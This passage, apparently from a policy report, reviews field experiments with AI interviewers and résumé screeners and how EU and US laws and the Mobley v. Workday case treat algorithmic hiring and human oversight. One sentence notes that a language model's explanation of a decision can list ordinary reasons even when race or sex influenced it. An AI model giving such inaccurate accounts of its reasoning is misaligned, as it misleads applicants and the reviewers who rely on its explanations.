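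The evidence for the test's value is strong, but the evidence on discrimination is weaker. Hoffman and colleagues use "bias" for any preference that works against the firm's interests, such as a liking for people with the same hobbies. They also couldn't see job offers, so hiring a yellow applicant after the green ones had turned the job down would wrongly count as an exception. The firms did not randomly decide which managers could override the test.

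Aka and colleagues cite Autor and Scarborough (2008), who found no evidence that standardized tests harmed minority applicants. Aka and colleagues also report that the résumé screener Cowgill studied selected better candidates than human reviewers did and gave more interviews to people with nontraditional backgrounds. This fits Cowgill's theory that an algorithm can improve on its training data, but only if past recruiters gave such candidates a chance often enough.

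Algorithms can also make discrimination easier to prove. An auditor can give a model the same application twice under different names, whereas a recruiter would remember the first one. The auditor can also inspect the model's training data and objective if the company keeps them and grants access. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* argues that this transparency would otherwise be unavailable, but adds that the benefits "do not happen automatically". Using software did not make the process transparent in Barcelona, where the vendor did not disclose how its platform ranked candidates.

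A fairer score can also reduce bias while people still make the assessments. In an earlier field experiment by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, evaluators who saw applicants' AI scores no longer rated women lower than men. The researchers estimated that the tool would have to be substantially biased against women before it produced less gender diversity than human assessment without AI. The experiment does not show what happens after an employer retrains the tool on those assessments.

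### Field experiments with AI interviews

An AI interviewer can change what recruiters know while leaving the decision to them. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this with applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. A recruitment firm randomly assigned applicants to be interviewed by a recruiter, to be interviewed by an AI voice agent, or to choose between the two. Recruiters then reviewed every interview, along with a language and analytical test, and decided whom to hire. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), the main comparison between AI and human interviewers covers 53,660 applications.

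In the first experiment by Aka and colleagues, all 1,108 candidates completed an AI interview, but only some recruiters saw the report. Their second experiment randomly assigned 34,493 applicants to a process with or without an AI interview. Avery and colleagues compared recorded interviews with live online ones and with no interview, and then compared AI and human scores.

| | Quality of selection | Differences between men and women |
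|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Henkel | 9.73% of applicants received offers after AI interviews and 8.70% after human ones | 3.30% reported gender discrimination after AI interviews and 5.98% after human ones |
| Aka and colleagues | In the first experiment, 46% of those shortlisted with the AI report passed the final interview, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it | In the second experiment, women dropped out of the AI interview about 1.4 points more often than men |
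| Avery and colleagues | AI scores predicted who would find a new job better than human scores did | Women were 5.1 points less likely to complete a recorded interview, but more likely to reach an AI shortlist than a human one |

The evidence on quality is encouraging. Applicants whom the voice agent interviewed were also 17% more likely to be hired and stay at least a month, and Jabarian and Henkel (2026) found no fall in the productivity of the people hired. The advantage in the first experiment by Aka and colleagues was measured among only 140 finalists, so its size is uncertain. Their second experiment found a similar difference of 20 points among 70 finalists, but chance could explain it. Two of these researchers are affiliated with the company that supplied the AI interviewer.

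Avery and colleagues used LinkedIn profiles to see who had found a new job or role within about a year. An AI score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 7.2 percentage point higher chance of finding one, compared with 3.9 points for the evaluators' score. The AI score still explained only about 2% of the variation in this outcome. It might also predict success partly because other employers used the same tool, since more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used the interview platform at the time.

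These experiments provide less evidence about discrimination. The fall in reported discrimination in the Philippines reflects how applicants felt about the interview, not whether equally able men and women received equal offers. The AI report used by Aka and colleagues tended to help younger, less experienced candidates whose résumés made them look weaker than they were. This could weaken the feedback loop in which people need experience to get the jobs that provide it.

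The interview format also affects which applicants stay. In the experiment by Avery and colleagues, 85% of applicants continued when there was no interview, 68% when the interview was live, and 40% when they had to record their answers. Women dropped out more often, which made the remaining pool about 5 percentage points more male. Whether applicants expected a person or an AI to score the recording made little difference, so the format, rather than the scoring, seems to have put off most of those who left. Applicants in the Philippines, who could talk with the AI, rated the experience about as highly as a human interview.

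Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* reports that letting applicants choose their interviewer benefits firms and highly skilled applicants but disadvantages less experienced ones. In the Philippines, 78% of applicants who could choose picked the AI interviewer, and those with lower test scores were more likely to do so.

Each experiment covered one hiring round and a narrow range of jobs. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian considers current voice AI best suited to structured jobs with many applicants.

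### Scale, appeals and responsibility

The main objection to reducing recruiters' discretion is that a popular tool repeats its errors at every company that uses it. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment in which leading language models favored women but disadvantaged Black men with identical qualifications. An employer that checked only the averages for men and women would not see the bias against Black men.

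Scale also makes a known fault easier to fix, because a vendor can correct one model faster than an employer can retrain hundreds of recruiters. But someone has to detect the fault first. If every recruiter follows the same tool, the accidental exceptions that Cowgill's theory relies on disappear. An employer that limits overrides therefore has more reason to deliberately interview some low-ranked applicants.

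Applicants also need a way to challenge a decision, which human control does not guarantee. In Barcelona, the analysts had the final say over the shortlist but kept no record of why they left someone out. A recorded AI interview could make an appeal easier because a second person can review the same answers. That person would need the authority to change the result and should not rely on the language model's explanation, which can list ordinary reasons even when race or sex influenced the decision.

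Responsibility becomes unclear when several organizations control parts of the process. In Barcelona, employers wrote the job requirements, TalentClue controlled the ranking, analysts chose the shortlist and employers made the final decision. Employers did not routinely report that decision back, so the agency could not check it for discrimination. Letting a recruiter make the final decision does not solve this if the recruiter can't see who was filtered out. Whatever the law requires of each party, someone needs access to the results from every stage and the power to stop using the tool.

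## Do laws test the model or the hiring decision?

When several organizations share a hiring process, as in Barcelona, lawmakers have to decide whether to regulate the tool's recommendations, the recruiter's decision or the final pattern of hires, and whether the duty falls on the employer or the tool's vendor. The table shows how the main European and American rules stood in early December 2026.

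| Law | Status for hiring tools | What it covers | Who must act | Repeated use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties start on 2 December 2027 | The tool's design and the conditions for overseeing it | Vendor and employer | Covered if the tool keeps learning in use, unclear if the vendor retrains it between releases |
| Title VII (US) | In force, with little federal enforcement of disparate impact | Unequal results of a hiring practice, automated or human | Employer, and possibly the vendor | No duty to retest |
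| New York City Local Law 144 | In force | The tool's output | Employer | New audit every year |
| California civil rights rules | In force | Discrimination through tools that make or assist decisions | Employer and its agents | Four years of records, but no compulsory test |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit delays it | Notices, records and applicants' rights | Vendor and employer | No impact assessment |

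### Oversight and feedback in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The duties for such software were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

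Article 14 requires the vendor to build the tool so that a person can oversee it effectively. That person must be able to understand the tool's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse a recommendation, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the employer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties cover the conditions for a good decision, not the decisions themselves. Article 14 doesn't limit how much recruiters can rely on the scores or require anyone to measure how many wrong scores they catch. Awareness may also be a weak safeguard, since warnings had no clear effect in two of the experiments described earlier.

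Article 15(4) covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that "continue to learn after being placed on the market". Vendors must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must mitigate any loops that remain. A ranking that updates every night from recruiters' clicks clearly falls under this rule.

It is less clear whether Article 15(4) applies when a vendor sells a fixed model, collects a year of recruiters' decisions and then releases a new version trained on them. On a narrow reading it doesn't, because neither version learns while employers are using it. But the loop in the career-break example works the same way whether retraining happens every night or once a year. On a broader reading, the "system" is the whole product, which keeps learning through its releases. The text supports either reading, and no court has had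 to choose between them because the duty has not taken effect.

Other articles close part of this gap. Article 10, which also covers fixed models, requires vendors to examine training data for bias, especially where outputs influence future inputs. Vendors must also monitor their tools after release. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, which the vendor of a hiring tool normally carries out itself. Retraining that the vendor planned for in the first assessment may not count as substantial.

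These rules are harder to apply to feedback loops that don't pass through the training data, such as those that run through recruiters' beliefs or a language model's prompt.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts important decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. By the same reasoning, a vendor's score could count as the hiring decision even though a recruiter formally makes that decision.

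### Disparate impact in US federal law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court applied it to a company that required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Court held that such a practice can be illegal even if the employer did not intend to discriminate.

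A disparate-impact case now has three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out:

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

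The practice that an applicant challenges under Title VII can be a model, a recruiter's interview or a fixed requirement. When a recruiter and a tool choose together, it is difficult to show which practice caused a disparity. If the applicant can show that the parts of the process can't be separated for analysis, Title VII allows the court to treat them as one practice.

The 0.8 warning line, known as the four-fifths guideline, comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. A court can still find discrimination when the ratio is above 0.8 or reject a claim when it is below. The Guidelines call for checking the whole selection process first, and usually its individual stages only if the overall result shows a gap.

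In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a balanced final result does not excuse a discriminatory stage in the selection process. If a tool shortlists women at 0.7 times the men's rate, and recruiters then favor women enough to make the overall rates equal, the women the tool rejected can still sue, so an employer can't rely on its recruiters to cancel out a biased model.

### Washington steps back

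In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against the use of disparate impact in federal enforcement. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, then told its staff to close by 30 September 2025 most investigations based only on disparate impact. Applicants can still sue on their own, according to the legal news site Mondaq. But most applicants can't see how an employer scored other people, so they are less likely than an agency to discover a pattern.

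On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, declared the EEOC's approach to disparate impact unconstitutional. The office reasoned that liability for unequal results pressures employers to base decisions on race. Under its opinion, selection procedures such as aptitude tests are presumed job-related, and employers are liable only for practices with no plausible connection to the job. The opinion also requires applicants to prove that the practice itself caused the gap between groups and that an equally effective alternative exists.

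Courts don't have to follow the opinion. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former leaders of federal equal employment agencies argue that the opinion relies heavily on a separate opinion by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) defends disparate impact as one of the few existing tools for holding employers accountable for automated screening. Burrows chaired the EEOC when it began applying the law to such systems.

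The EEOC may soon rescind the 1978 Guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal to rescind them went to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the government's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but no final rule had appeared by early December. Rescission would remove the EEOC's version of the four-fifths guideline but leave Title VII and the Supreme Court's decisions in place.

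In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) also proposed ending the reports in which large employers count their workers by race and sex. Those reports help identify employers whose workforces differ sharply from others in the same industry, though they can't show how a tool treats applicants.

### New York, California and Colorado

New York City's Local Law 144 is the clearest example of a law that tests the model. Before using an automated hiring tool, an employer must have an independent audit no more than a year old, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates selection or scoring rates by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these. The calculation doesn't cover what recruiters do with the scores, and the law doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool if one group's rate is much lower than another's. A yearly audit could reveal that these rates had shifted after retraining,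 but not whether biased human decisions had caused the shift. Pooling data across jobs can also hide gaps in individual jobs.

Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet that description. The missing reports therefore don't prove that hundreds of employers broke the law, but they make violations hard to detect.

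Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but enforcement has been weak. The city reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. In December 2025, the state comptroller's auditors reported at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

California's rules come closer to covering the assisted decision. Since October 2025, the state's civil rights regulations have applied to systems that make an employment decision or help a person make one. Employers must keep the data for four years. They don't have to test for bias, but a court can consider whether they did, how recent and thorough the testing was, and how they responded to the results. An employer that tested its first model, then retrained it five times without testing again, would have a weaker defense than one that kept testing.

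Colorado has moved in the opposite direction. Its 2024 AI law would have required employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which drops that duty (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

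The remaining provisions require transparency and documentation, and give applicants rights, when a tool "materially influences" an important decision. That wording covers many assisted decisions, but applicants learn from a notice only that a tool was involved, not whether it treated groups differently. The law starts on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

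### *Mobley v. Workday*

More than 11,500 organizations use Workday's HR software. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability at the many employers that rejected him. The case could decide whether a vendor is liable for its software's recommendations when employers make the final hiring decision.

Judge Rita Lin ruled in 2024 that Workday was not an employment agency but could be liable as the employers' agent. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that she ruled this way because it was plausible that customers had delegated to Workday their traditional role of rejecting and advancing candidates. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC supported Mobley at that stage,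 citing guidance that it later deleted.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. She treated Workday's use of AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen" applicants as one policy that affected them all. Several rulings followed in 2026:

- In March, Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, as the trade publication HR Dive reported. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that question immediately.
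- In May, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it.
- In June, Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed but dismissed a race-based disparate-impact claim and a claim about Workday's own hiring.

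The change in federal policy is less likely to affect the age claim, because the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not cover age discrimination. On 10 November, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to refuse wider classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that it "made none of the decisions". Workday argues that two different companies built the three features in dispute, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. A hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

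No ruling has yet found that the tools discriminate. Workday's argument has some force, because the same score can have very different effects at an employer that reads every application and one that reads only the top of the list. But if each applicant has to prove what happened at each employer, a bias that is small at any one of them may never be challenged in court. On the employer's side, Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defense against a discrimination claim.

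### How far an employer may correct for group

An employer that finds a gap can't always close it directly. Since 1991, Title VII has banned adjusting the scores of employment tests, or using different cutoffs, because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. This rules out group-aware thresholds for such tests, and probably also the earlier idea of tilting a model toward women to offset recruiters' preference for men.

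*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) limits how employers can correct for disparities after people have taken a test. The New Haven, Connecticut, fire department discarded the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court held that this was discrimination, because the department lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. The Court also accepted that an employer may consider fairness to every group when it designs a test. Pymetrics' method of choosing among models before anyone applies is closer to what the Court accepted than re-ranking applicants by sex is.

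The Office of Legal Counsel would narrow this room further, arguing that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. Taken literally, that could include choosing a model for its better adverse impact ratio. Yet the third step of a disparate-impact case still depends on finding an alternative with less impact, which requires comparing the options' effects on each group.

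Temporary hiring programs have also become riskier. The EEOC rescinded its affirmative action guidelines in June 2026, so employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on them as a defense (Venable, *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines*, 2026). A 1979 Supreme Court decision that permits some voluntary programs still stands, although the Office of Legal Counsel doubts that it remains sound.

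EU law leaves employers somewhat more room to favor an underrepresented group. In *Marschall* (1997), the Court of Justice allowed a public employer to prefer equally qualified women where they were underrepresented, provided it also considered each male candidate's individual circumstances. The Digital Omnibus widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This makes gaps between groups easier to find but does not in itself permit different cutoffs for each group.

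### Does compulsory human review protect applicants?

Using a human reviewer can also exempt an employer from a rule. From January 2027, California's privacy regulations give people new rights when software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer avoids the corresponding duties if a person understands the software's output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. This gives employers a reason to involve people properly or to claim falsely that they have.

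Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that these policies can do harm. Green examined 41 of them and found that people are generally unable to oversee algorithms in the way the policies expect. He also found that the promise of oversight makes faulty tools seem acceptable and lets vendors and agencies shift responsibility to the person who made the final decision. Green would reverse the burden of proof, requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, with public review before it goes ahead.

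Green wrote about governments, but the argument applies fairly well to employers. Workday's defense relies on its customers' control of hiring, and a spokesperson told HR Dive that its tools have "human oversight at their core". In the ICO's example, a manager glanced at red-rated applicants before rejecting them. The employer could have claimed that a human made the decision, even though the manager exercised little judgment.

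*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) argues that oversight can work if the overseer has the power to change the outcome, adequate information, self-control and the right intentions. Requiring these conditions goes further than requiring a signature, and Article 14 covers some of them. Oversight can also help an applicant whose case is unusual, since a model that performs well on average may still assess one CV wrongly.

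The hiring evidence partly supports each side. Recruiters at Jobindex could search beyond the recommended list and passed on only part of its bias, so power and information seem to help overseers correct a model's errors. But they don't remove the overseers' own bias, which persisted among the European professionals even when the tool was fair.

Green's demand for evidence is therefore the stronger position for hiring, and an employer could meet it at modest cost. The employer could give recruiters some deliberately wrong scores for fictional applicants, then check how many they correct and whether they do so equally often for each group. None of the laws in the table requires such a test.
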